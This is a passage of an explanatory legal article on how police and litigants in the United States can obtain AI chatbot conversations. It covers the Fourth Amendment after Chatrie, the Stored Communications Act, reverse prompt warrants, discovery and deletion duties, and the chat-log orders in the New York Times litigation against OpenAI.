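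Timing mattered in a similar way in the Palisades case. According to MCAC's *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use* (2026), an agent testified that shortly after investigators served a search warrant, Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT how to delete all his video messages from iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Someone might ordinarily ask this to free up storage space, but asking just after a search suggests that he wanted to hide something, although it could have been embarrassing rather than criminal.

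The surrounding messages can be more informative than the date. If the previous message in the family's account reads "My detective arrives in chapter four", the question probably belongs to the story. If the next one is about how soon a life insurer pays out, the question looks much worse for the husband. Neither message is conclusive, because people sometimes present a request as fiction to avoid a refusal, and a widower with a mortgage has an honest reason to ask about insurance. But police who search only for words such as "pushed" and print the matching lines will miss both messages. A defendant therefore needs the whole conversation, and usually other conversations from the weeks around it.

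A sinister-looking message is weaker evidence when it comes from a heavy chatbot user than when it comes from someone who has asked a chatbot ten questions in his life. A prompt is strong evidence only if a guilty person would be much more likely to write it than an innocent one. Investigators who read thousands of messages after a death are looking for anything that seems sinister in hindsight, not for one sentence they chose in advance. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that one in 2,000 innocent messages would look bad in hindsight. An innocent person with 8,000 messages would have about four of them on average, and the chance of having none would be about 2 percent.

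Police may also need to establish who was typing. Account data can show that somebody signed in from the family's internet connection at 9:40 p.m., but all three people in the house use that connection. Police would need to know whose device it was and who was home. Spelling and style might help, and so might the rest of the conversation if the writer mentions homework or a shift at work. In the Maine case, agents didn't have to work this out because the administrator had told one of them that the prompts were his.

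In the staircase case, who asked the question could reverse the meaning of the evidence. If the husband was at work at 9:40 and the son was at a friend's house, the woman probably asked it. She may have been idly curious, but she may also have been afraid that someone would push her, which would give the police a reason to ask who had frightened her.

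## Do police need a warrant to read someone's chats?

Police in the United States probably need a warrant, although the Supreme Court has not yet decided a chatbot case. If a subpoena were enough, a detective could demand the staircase question from the family's ChatGPT account without asking a judge first. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* mentions arson, child exploitation, fraud and vandalism cases in which investigators sought or used chatbot histories.

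The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches, but it restrains only the government. The Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose, both to police and to others.

### From deposit slips to phone locations

In early Fourth Amendment cases, courts mostly asked whether officers had trespassed on someone's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), a wiretap case, the Supreme Court added a second test. Police also conduct a search when they intrude on something a person tries to keep private, if society accepts that expectation of privacy as reasonable. A search for evidence usually requires a warrant.

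Two Supreme Court decisions in the 1970s greatly weakened constitutional privacy protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the cheques and deposit slips his bank held, because he had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. This is the third-party doctrine, under which people lose constitutional privacy protection for information they give to someone else. Applied literally, it would leave chats with no constitutional protection, since every prompt goes to the provider.

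The Court has been pulling back from the third-party doctrine for phones. *Riley v. California* (2014) required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, even though officers may search that person's handbag without one. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned a company's records rather than the phone itself. Police investigating a string of robberies had ordered a phone company to provide seven days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court called this a search and declined to apply the doctrine for two reasons. The records revealed far more than deposit slips or dialled numbers, and the suspect had not really "shared" them, because a phone produces them whenever it is in use and people can hardly live without one.

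*Carpenter* left open whether police could take less than a week of records without a warrant. Many lower courts read the decision narrowly in cases about other kinds of digital surveillance, according to Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher who analysed the Maine warrant.

### What the Court decided in Chatrie

On May 20, 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had no suspect, but the robber seemed to have been talking on a phone as he approached. They obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify whose phones were inside a virtual boundary around a place. This boundary had a radius of 150 metres.

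Google had the data because hundreds of millions of people had turned on Location History, a service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Google gave police anonymous data on 19 users. Officers chose nine of them, looked at two hours of each user's movements, then asked for the names of three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the police had a warrant, but Chatrie argued that it was invalid. The government replied that this didn't matter because looking at two hours of Google's records was not a search, so the police didn't need a warrant. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the government's argument by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six, and Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result for different reasons.

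Kagan first rejected the argument about the two hours, because even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer. She also denied that the Fourth Amendment exempts small searches, since an officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only the rug has still conducted a search. If that holds for chats, police could not avoid the warrant requirement by asking for a single conversation.

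The government's other argument was that Chatrie had chosen to share his movements, because Location History was optional and only about a third of Google account holders used it. Kagan replied that Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on, without saying in the prompt how often it would record their location, and had warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Her second, much broader answer was that almost everything on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in, including sending an email or uploading a photo, and that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

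The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. That depends on whether police had probable cause (a fair probability of finding evidence) for each step and described each step precisely. The Court left those questions to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia. It also did not rule out searches without a warrant in emergencies.

The Supreme Court also left open whether its ruling would help Chatrie. Courts often exclude evidence from an illegal search, but they make an exception when officers relied on a warrant in good faith. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, put Chatrie's chances of overcoming that exception at "virtually zero", and NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) agrees that Chatrie will almost certainly lose on this point.

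### Do the same reasons cover chats?

Kagan's point about revealing information applies more strongly to chats than to locations. The government had argued that one stop at a doctor's office doesn't show why the patient went, but a patient who asks a chatbot about the appointment types the reason into the chat.

Kagan also worried about how easily police could look into the past. Officers no longer have to choose a suspect and follow him, because the company has already recorded everyone. That worry applies to chats too, but less fully. Location History could log a phone 720 times a day whether or not its owner touched it, while a chatbot stores what someone chose to type. People can also avoid chatbots, or use a temporary chat, much more easily than they can avoid being somewhere. A judge who thinks *Chatrie* is mainly about constant tracking could decline to extend it to chats for these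 reasons.

Her third reason, by contrast, supports protecting chats. Kagan wrote that people use Location History as a personal journal, which they consult and can edit. She compared it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user reasonably regards as his own even when Google stores them. A chat history is more like a journal than a list of map coordinates is, because the user wrote half of it. The comparison is not a binding ruling on emails, let alone chats, because neither was at issue in the case. But a lower court would need a good reason to protect a calendar entry about a medical appointment and not a long conversation about the diagnosis. EFF similarly argues that a question to a chatbot deserves the protection that letters, emails and search queries have.

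Kagan wrote throughout about phones, which leaves some doubt about whether her reasoning covers other devices. It would be strange if the woman who asked ChatGPT about her lease had constitutional protection when she typed on her phone but lost it when she opened the same conversation on her laptop. Older decisions about the home may protect smart speaker recordings. The Court held in 1984 that police conducted a search when they used a beeper to learn whether an object was inside a house, and in 2001 that pointing a heat sensor at a house was also a search. An Echo recording reveals much more about what is going on inside a home than the beeper or the heat sensor did.

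### Is typing to a company different?

The remaining reason in *Chatrie*, that users do not truly share their location with Google, is the hardest to apply to chatbot conversations. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT is addressing OpenAI's own system, whereas someone who emails a friend through Gmail uses Google to carry the message. The Court has long held that a person who confides in someone else takes the risk that the listener will repeat what they said. Sending a prompt is also a deliberate act, unlike a phone's signal to a cell tower. Kagan's complaint about Google's nagging does not help a person who opened a chatbot because they wanted to talk to it.

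Kagan said sharing information normally means wanting a third party to see or use it. A chatbot user does want the provider's system to use the prompt, because it can't answer otherwise.

But people who turned on Location History also wanted Google to use their data. The Court held that they had not truly shared it, even though they got commute updates and recommendations based on their usual movements in return. Letting software process data to provide a service doesn't seem to count as confiding in someone. In *Miller*, the Court stressed that bank employees saw the customer's papers in the ordinary course of business. OpenAI staff, by contrast, review only some conversations, such as those its software has flagged as dangerous, and those flagged chats would be the government's best test case.

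On balance, *Chatrie* favours the user. A judge who wants to limit the ruling to location data could still rely on the opposing argument, and a provider's design choices could strengthen that argument. Before the decision, lawyers on a panel summarised in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* warned that how a chatbot service collects, stores and shares conversations could change the constitutional analysis.

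Alito's dissent shows how the government might argue such a case and why it might lose. He imagined Chatrie hiring a travel agency that suggests places to visit and, in return, keeps a detailed record of his trips for its own business. Alito wrote that a grand jury could subpoena that record, and Chatrie would have no constitutional objection, under the Fourth Amendment as courts understood it for its first century. With few changes, the example would describe someone planning a holiday with Gemini.

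Alito also placed Google searches and Amazon purchases "squarely within the third-party doctrine", but he could not see how the majority would keep them there. He pointed out that modern bank records can show which clinics people visit and which churches they give money to, and that police can still get those records without a warrant under *Miller*. He warned that the warrant requirement might soon reach all digital surveillance. A defence lawyer arguing for protection of chats could quote that warning.

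Gorsuch shared part of this complaint, asking whether the majority was giving the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial". But he reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that Location History was Chatrie's personal property, one of his "effects". Google's terms called it the user's information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. In Gorsuch's view, Chatrie still owned the data after handing it to Google, just as a driver still owns a car after giving the keys to a valet.

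Gorsuch's approach could protect chats without any argument about how much privacy people expect. It would depend more on the provider's terms and on state property law, which in Virginia expressly treats computer data as property. It fits less well with the notes a chatbot writes about a user, or with copies the user cannot see or delete. Since Gorsuch wrote only for himself, lower courts will probably start with Kagan's test.

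*Chatrie v. United States*, an advisory from NACDL, the criminal defence lawyers' association that litigated the case, already suggests ways to apply the ruling to other surveillance technologies. According to NC Criminal Law, a more neutral source, the decision puts the third-party doctrine in serious doubt for digital information.

### The Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, when few people had email. It covers two kinds of company. An electronic communication service, such as an email provider, lets users send or receive messages. A remote computing service, such as a cloud storage company, stores or processes data for the public. One company can be both, and critics have long complained that the distinction doesn't suit the modern internet.

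The Act has separate rules for content and account data. It defines content as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, which for a chatbot would include any picture or video the system generates. The table gives the main rules but omits exceptions such as emergencies.

| Who wants the records | Content | Account data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police | A warrant; for some content, the 1986 wording also allows a subpoena or court order if the user gets notice | A subpoena for basic details such as name and payment method; a court order or warrant for the rest |
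| Anyone outside government, including a criminal defendant | Provider may not disclose it without consent | Provider may disclose it |

The option for police to subpoena content has mattered little in practice since 2010, when the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for the content of emails. Large technology companies now usually insist on a warrant. The Stored Communications Act's exceptions to its ban on disclosing content do not include a subpoena from a private party.

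All this helps chatbot users only if the Act covers chatbots. Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it does. She argues first that a message doesn't need a human recipient. For more than 20 years, courts have treated data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications. They have also treated search queries and information typed into web forms, which seem much like prompts, as content.

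She also draws on a paper by two surveillance law experts, Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who studied how Congress came to write the Act. They conclude that a prompt to an AI service is the content of an electronic communication "even if there is no second party or communicant", and that an AI company is at least a remote computing service. This seems the easier of the two categories to defend. The woman with the lease sent OpenAI a document for its computers to work on, which is processing in a fairly ordinary sense.

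The website cases establish that a message to a company's server is a communication, but the Act's restrictions apply only if the company is also a covered service. An online shop receives electronic communications through its order form, but that alone hardly makes it an email provider. A chatbot would count as an electronic communication service only if a court accepted that talking to the company's own system is enough.

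Pfefferkorn treats the Maine warrant application as a concession by the government that the Act applies to AI companies. The agent who applied for the warrant relied on the Act for the court's power to issue it, and cited its sections on both kinds of service. But she admits that he may simply have copied the wording from his usual template for email warrants. The FBI also used a warrant to get Grok prompts, but that warrant is sealed, so the public can't tell what law it cited.

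It may be harder to persuade judges than agents who use templates that the Act covers AI chatbots. One court has found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act covers ChatGPT.

### A murder defendant's subpoena

A California murder case could weaken the Act's protection in a different way. Prosecutors charged Adrian Pina with murdering his brother Samuel and attempting to murder another man. His lawyers subpoenaed Meta and Snap, which runs Snapchat, for Samuel's social media posts and messages from the two years before he died, because they thought these might show that Samuel was violent. Snap refused and Meta ignored the demand, according to Justia's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*. The trial judge ordered both companies to comply.

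Snap and Meta relied on the Act, which courts had generally read to block such subpoenas. In July 2024 the California Court of Appeal held that the Act did not protect the companies, because they could access and use their customers' information for their own business.

The wording of the law gives this argument some support. The ban on disclosure by a remote computing service covers content the company holds "solely" to provide storage or processing. It doesn't apply if the company may look at the content to provide other services. For an electronic communication service, the ban covers messages stored temporarily on their way to someone or stored for backup. A company that keeps messages to help it sell advertising is keeping them for more than backup.

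This reading would clearly be a problem for chatbot providers. Several of them use some conversations to train models, so the copies they keep serve their own business as well as the user's. The Act might still cover a business account whose contract forbids training, but not a free account on the same chatbot. A person's training setting might even determine whether a stranger could subpoena their chats.

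Meta's *Petition for Review* argued that the ruling would strip protection from almost every modern service. EFF, with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Mozilla Corporation, told the California Supreme Court that people can reasonably expect a provider not to disclose their messages even though it can access them. Most people surely think of email that way. But a statute can protect less than people expect, and the word "solely" is hard to reconcile with that expectation.

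Pina's side has a serious argument about fairness. Suppose police charge the husband in the staircase case, and he says his wife had complained of dizziness for weeks. If she had described it to a chatbot on her own account, prosecutors could get the conversation with a warrant. His lawyer can't apply for a warrant, and under the usual reading of the Act, a subpoena to the provider would fail. Only prosecutors could force the company to hand over a conversation that might help clear him. He could ask the judge to press them to seek it, or try to get consent from whoever controls her estate, but neither is certain to work.

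The California Supreme Court agreed on September 18, 2024, to review the appeal ruling (case S286267), and the parties finished their main briefs in January 2025. GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court* lists the two questions: whether the Act bars disclosure in response to a criminal defendant's subpoena, and whether the trial judge had good cause to support this subpoena. As of September 8, 2026, the court had not sent the letter that normally precedes oral argument, according to At the Lectern's *The court's docket still has some old undecided cases* (2026). The case still appears to be undecided. Until the court rules, other California judges can follow the 2024 appeal ruling but do not have to, and federal courts can interpret the federal law differently.

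Even after a final ruling for Pina, police could not demand chats with only a subpoena, because the Fourth Amendment would still apply to the chats and, after *Chatrie*, probably requires a warrant. The bigger change would be in what companies could disclose voluntarily. The Act bars them from giving police information on their own initiative, with exceptions such as emergencies, while the Fourth Amendment generally doesn't. Without the Act, only other privacy laws and a provider's own promises to users would limit what it could volunteer to police or a litigant.

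### Warrants that start with the words

An ordinary warrant for chats names a person or an account. With a reverse prompt warrant, police might instead choose a phrase or topic and a range of dates, and the provider would search every user's conversations for matches. If the provider followed the procedure in *Chatrie*, it would first give police the matching chats without names. Officers would then pick chats of interest, ask for more from those accounts, and finally ask for the users' identities.

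The Maine warrant used prompts in this way, but only one account was likely to match them. Best Lawyers calls it a targeted demand, while Pfefferkorn calls it a reverse warrant.

A demand could instead cover everyone who asked ChatGPT in a particular month whether a doctor can tell a fall from a push. If one in a million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users asked something similar, a made-up but not absurd rate, the search would produce 800 accounts. At most one would belong to the husband. The rest might include novelists, nurses, law students and some women afraid of their own husbands.

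Police could cut the number by asking only for chats that contain exact words, but they rarely know the wording, and people can ask a chatbot the same question in many ways. Finding every version of the staircase question would require running software over everybody's chats to judge what each one means.

According to Pfefferkorn's summary of his paper, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm thinks that the Stored Communications Act probably doesn't authorise reverse searches, and that such searches probably violate the Fourth Amendment. The Act's text somewhat supports the first point, since it refers to records about "a subscriber to or customer of" a service, which sounds like a particular person. The government could answer that singular words in federal law normally include the plural.

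The constitutional objection seems stronger. A warrant requires probable cause and a particular description of what police will search. Brian Owsley, a former federal magistrate judge quoted by Stanford CIS (2025), points out that traditional warrants "begin with a suspect", while keyword warrants work backwards. In the staircase example, police have no evidence that the killer asked a chatbot anything, whereas the robber in *Chatrie* seemed to be holding a phone.

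Much depends on when the search begins. Gorsuch wrote that police had already searched Chatrie's data at the first step, when they compelled Google to rummage through it. On that view, executing a reverse prompt warrant means searching every user's chats, and it is hard to imagine probable cause for that. The government could argue instead that software that scans a billion conversations and returns 800 has searched only those 800. Kagan's majority opinion did not decide which view is right.

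Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have struck down at least the second and third steps in *Chatrie*. The warrant told officers to "attempt" to narrow the list but gave them no criteria, and they did not go back to the magistrate. They asked for more data on all 19 devices and settled for nine only because Google insisted. A reverse prompt warrant could meet her objection by requiring a judge's approval before police see more of anyone's chats. This would protect most of the 800 from having their names disclosed, but it would not limit the first search.

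Courts have not resolved any of this since June. The day after *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court threw out geofence rulings from Texas's highest criminal court and the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit and told both to reconsider, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (Mealey's, 2026). Chatrie's own case is back with the Fourth Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled yet. The full Fourth Circuit split seven to seven in 2025 on whether there had been a search, and most of the seven who found one thought the warrant was defective. The Fifth Circuit went further in 2024, holding in *United States v. Smith* that geofence warrants are the kind of general warrant the Fourth Amendment was written to forbid.

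Search terms are the closest comparison to prompts, and the main rulings on them came before *Chatrie*. In December 2025 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court decided *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*. Police investigating a sexual assault had used records of Google searches to look for the attacker. There was no majority opinion, but three of the seven justices said that people have no Fourth Amendment rights in their search terms, and a fourth said she would agree if she had to decide (Kerr, 2025, *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?*). After *Chatrie*, a court that takes the same view of chats will have to explain why typing into a search box differs from the ordinary phone use that Kagan protected.

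In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Colorado's highest court called a keyword warrant "constitutionally defective" but still let prosecutors use what police had found, because the officers had acted in good faith, according to Reason's *Odd Colorado Ruling Upholds Internet Keyword Search Warrant*.

The First Amendment gives users another argument, and it may work better for prompts than it did for Amazon in Arkansas. A reverse prompt warrant would identify people by a question they had asked, so someone researching abortion, a banned political group or a way out of a marriage could reasonably decide not to ask. Best Lawyers suggests that a First Amendment challenge could be as strong as one based on the Fourth Amendment.

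Geofence warrants show how fast such a method can spread before courts settle its legality. Google received its first in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. They eventually made up over a quarter of the warrants it received in the United States, according to Pfefferkorn. In July 2025 Google moved Location History onto users' own devices, and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. The Supreme Court ruled on the method about a year later.

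The good-faith exception makes a similar delay likely for prompts. The first officers to use a broad reverse prompt warrant could argue that a judge had signed it and no court had ruled such warrants illegal. Even if an appeals court later agreed with Ohm, prosecutors would probably keep the evidence, and most of the people whose chats police had read would have no criminal case in which to challenge the search.

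## Can an opponent in a lawsuit obtain someone's chats?

An opponent can usually obtain relevant chats if the person who wrote them is a party to the lawsuit. Getting them from the provider is much harder, because the Stored Communications Act probably forbids the company to hand them over. But when someone sues the provider, strangers' chats can become evidence. In copyright litigation against OpenAI, a judge has ordered the company to give its opponents more than 100 million conversation logs with names removed, mostly from people who have nothing to do with the dispute.

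### When the user is a party

Suppose the woman who asked ChatGPT about her lease moves out in March, and her landlord sues her for the remaining rent. She says she left because the heating failed in February and he would not fix it. If she told ChatGPT in November that she wanted to be out by spring, her landlord would want that conversation as evidence that she already wanted to leave before the heating failed.

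In federal court, discovery covers material relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. A rent dispute would normally go to a state court, but many states have similar rules. The November conversation is relevant because it suggests another reason for leaving. Her chats about an illness probably aren't relevant, unless she says the cold made her ill.

Proportionality depends partly on how much money is at stake and how much the search would cost. A judge is unlikely to make her pay a lawyer to read three years of chats in a dispute about $4,000 in rent, and may limit the search to certain months and search terms. Her side would normally do the searching, so the landlord would get the relevant conversations but not her password. But a search for "lease" would miss a message that said only "I need to be out of here by spring".

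Someone in a lawsuit can't refuse to hand over her ChatGPT chats just because they are on OpenAI's servers. The argument that she has "control" of them because she can download them rests on older cases about other technology, which Colorado Lawyer describes. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), a federal court found that the city controlled text messages held by its pager company because it could ask for them. In *Al Noaimi v. Zaid* (2012), a federal court in Kansas made a litigant consent to the release of his stored emails. A ChatGPT user has a weaker excuse than Detroit had, since she can export her chats without asking anyone. By the same logic, a company that can export its employees' chats may have to produce them when someone sues it.

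Some parties manage to withhold their chats. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, has an in-house tool called ChatExplorer that uses OpenAI's models. OpenAI wanted the tool's logs because it thought they would undercut the Times's claim that OpenAI's models harm journalism. The Times invoked reporters' privilege, which protects journalists' confidential material, and the court refused to make it hand over the logs. OpenAI (2025) was still contesting that decision in December 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI also asked for the prompts and outputs behind an exhibit in the Times's complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

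### Deleting chats once a lawsuit is likely

The woman with the lease could get into trouble for deleting the November conversation, depending mainly on when she does it. In federal courts, the duty to keep evidence begins when someone knows, or should know, that it may matter to a lawsuit, which can be well before anyone files one. If she cleared her history in December, when she and the landlord were on good terms, she probably did nothing wrong, but if she did it the day after his lawyer wrote to her, she probably broke the duty.

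Once the duty begins, she also has to stop any automatic deletion of relevant material, which lawyers call a litigation hold. Colorado Lawyer recommends that parties export their prompts, the replies and their account settings. Temporary chats are risky because the provider will delete them within weeks, and they will be lost unless she has saved a copy.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties for losing electronic evidence. It applies when someone failed to take reasonable steps to keep the evidence and nothing can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order only what is needed to cure the harm. The Times and the other news publishers suing OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026) cite a 2024 case in which a New York federal court stopped a publisher from using any evidence derived from data it had lost.

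A judge can impose the harshest penalties only after finding that the person meant to keep the evidence from the other side. The judge can then presume that the lost chats were unfavourable to her, tell jurors that they may or must presume this, or decide the whole case against her. Intent is hard to prove when a provider's ordinary settings deleted the chats, but much easier when a user deleted one awkward conversation and left the rest, or asked ChatGPT beforehand whether her landlord could read it.

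### Sending the provider a subpoena

If the woman has deleted her history, the landlord might ask OpenAI for it. Courts have repeatedly refused to enforce such demands against email and social media companies. In *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010), a federal court in California held that the Stored Communications Act barred Facebook and MySpace from disclosing private messages in response to civil subpoenas. In spring 2026, Colorado Lawyer predicted that courts would treat chatbots similarly, but noted that there was no known reported decision directly on the question.

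The Act restricts the provider, not the user, so a judge could still order her to consent to disclosure, as the Kansas court did with the emails. If the landlord wants her sister's chats about the move, he can subpoena the sister for her own copies, even though she is not a party to the lawsuit. The sister can object that the demand is too broad or burdensome, but she would probably have to pay for a lawyer to do it well.

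Companies have their own reasons to defend the Act, because without it anyone with a rent dispute could send OpenAI a subpoena. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby group, has filed a brief supporting the Act's protection in the California dispute over a dead man's social media messages. According to the brief, *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025), the Act shields businesses as well as consumers from burdensome demands.

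### The order to keep deleted chats

The Act has protected users much less in the litigation against OpenAI, where OpenAI is a party and has to produce its own records. The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to build their AI systems. Other publishers and book authors brought similar cases, and a federal court in New York handles them together. One issue is how often ChatGPT repeats the publishers' articles to its users. Users' chats are the best evidence of this, so the publishers wanted OpenAI to stop deleting them.

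On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs. The order expressly covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and chats that privacy laws might require it to delete. Willison quotes the key paragraph in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*.

The order affected people on ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and most developers who built on OpenAI's models. It did not affect Enterprise or Edu customers, or developers with zero-retention agreements, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). Someone who had asked about a divorce on a free account therefore couldn't permanently delete that chat, although employees of a bank with an Enterprise plan could still delete theirs. OpenAI said it would store the data separately and let only a small legal and security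 team access it.

Two users tried to intervene in the case to object, and both failed. Wang rejected the first, who had filed on behalf of his company, because a company needs a lawyer to draft its filings (Belanger, 2025, *Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users*). The order made OpenAI keep chats without letting anyone else read them, so Wang was right that it was not mass surveillance in the usual sense. But it left users relying on OpenAI to argue for their privacy, and OpenAI also had an interest in keeping evidence away from the publishers.

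District Judge Sidney Stein, who supervises the case, rejected OpenAI's objections in June 2025. But the two sides agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats as of September 26, 2025, and Wang approved the agreement on October 9. Colorado Lawyer was therefore out of date when it described the order as still in force in 2026.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to save deleted chats, but still required it to keep those it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to go on saving chats from accounts linked to nearly 90 websites that the publishers had named, most of them apparently news sites.

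OpenAI said in October 2025 that it still held some data from April to September of that year, but would not give the data to the Times or anyone else "at this time". This was less alarming than the July headline *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* (Belanger, 2025).

### Twenty million conversations

Most of the conversations OpenAI had to hand over were ones that users had not deleted. The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. According to Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025), the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024, so a chat that someone wrote and deleted in June 2025 should not be in it.

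In October 2025 the two sides disagreed about the terms of their agreement. The publishers expected to receive the whole sample. OpenAI said it had only meant to search the sample and produce the conversations that involved the publishers' work. According to OpenAI's December brief, the publishers estimated that these made up between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of ChatGPT conversations. In a sample of 20 million, that would be between 200 and 1,200 conversations.

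On November 7, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, and on December 3 she refused to reconsider. She found that the other conversations were relevant too because of OpenAI's main defence, fair use, which allows some copying without permission. OpenAI argues in part that people mostly use ChatGPT for things that have nothing to do with the publishers' articles. A conversation about a recipe, for example, is a small piece of evidence for that.

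She also thought three safeguards protected users well enough: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting what the parties could do with the data.

On January 5, 2026, Stein upheld Wang's orders. He could overturn them only if they were clearly wrong or contrary to law, so his ruling doesn't mean he would have made the same choice. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs.

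OpenAI relied mainly on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which a federal appeals court overturned an order giving the Securities and Exchange Commission thousands of wiretapped conversations, many of them irrelevant and involving innocent people. Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy than those callers. The wiretaps were secret and possibly illegal, whereas nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep its logs, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). He also stressed that users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company.

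The contrast with wiretaps is fair, but the point about voluntary submission is weaker than Stein suggested. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash has not agreed to show the question to the Times's lawyers. Six months later, in *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court refused to treat ordinary phone use as a surrender of privacy. That decision limits government searches, so it does not undo Stein's ruling in a private lawsuit, but the next provider in OpenAI's position can cite it when a judge weighs users' privacy.

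Stein also rejected OpenAI's argument that Wang should have ordered the less intrusive search. OpenAI had offered to search for strings of words from the publishers' articles, and to use software that sorts conversations by topic to show how people use ChatGPT. In 2021, another New York federal judge had chosen search terms in a case about users' chats with the weight-loss app Noom. Wang said that case was different because every conversation in this one was relevant to fair use.

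OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer people, and it would probably have found most verbatim copying. But the publishers would have had to trust their opponent's search, and they might never have known if it missed paraphrased articles. A neutral expert could have addressed much of this problem by searching the whole sample and showing both sides only the results.

OpenAI also complained that the court had shielded the Times's own chats but not those of people outside the lawsuit. The complaint is partly fair, because the Times had lawyers in court to protect its chats and those people did not. But removing names would have done little for the Times, since everybody would still have known whose logs they were.

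### What de-identification removes

De-identification means removing the details that show who wrote something. OpenAI's process took out names, contact details and identifying numbers. The company told Stein the process was not designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as medical details, personal finances, trading strategies or confidential source code.

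Private details can also identify someone when combined. Suppose the woman with the lease had written that she was the only vet in a small town and that her landlord was the mayor. Even with her name and address removed, many people in the town could tell who she was.

OpenAI reminded the court that in 2006 AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names. Two Times reporters identified one of the users from her searches. The ChatGPT sample is less risky because a protective order limits who can see it, and because it contains at most about one in every thousand of OpenAI's logs, so most people in it probably appear only a few times. AOL put its data on the public internet and grouped each person's searches together, which made it easy to build up a picture of them. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* adds that access controls are meant to stop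 the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material.

The chance that someone will identify a particular user is therefore probably small. But people may mind lawyers and experts reading about their illness or their marriage even if nobody learns their name, and de-identification doesn't help with that.

Removing more can make the data useless as evidence. OpenAI first produced the sample on December 15, 2025, three weeks before Stein ruled, because Wang had refused to pause her order. The News Plaintiffs said OpenAI had used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, which Wang calculated was over a thousand per log. She called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on January 22, 2026, but the publishers complained that many of their own names and web addresses were still missing. They needed to search for those words, and hiding them had no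 obvious benefit for users' privacy.

### Another 88 million logs

On March 9, 2026, Wang issued a much larger order, requiring OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) confirms the number and explains that the publishers wanted these logs because they predate a filter OpenAI installed to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. The logs are therefore more likely than later ones to contain copied text.

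The News Plaintiffs describe two research collections, one of 78 million logs and one of 10 million, from which OpenAI had already removed identifying details for its own purposes. It had assembled the larger one by June 2023, long before any judge asked for the chats. Wang left the privacy terms of the handover to a confidential settlement conference, so the users cannot check how well those terms protect them.

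The News Plaintiffs learned more about these collections when they questioned an OpenAI witness under oath. On July 9, 2026, they asked the court to penalise the company for hiding its ability to search its data and for destroying evidence. They say it deleted about a million of the 20 million conversations chosen for the sample and replaced them with others, even though Wang had ordered it to stop deleting. They want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell jurors that the company deleted billions of logs.

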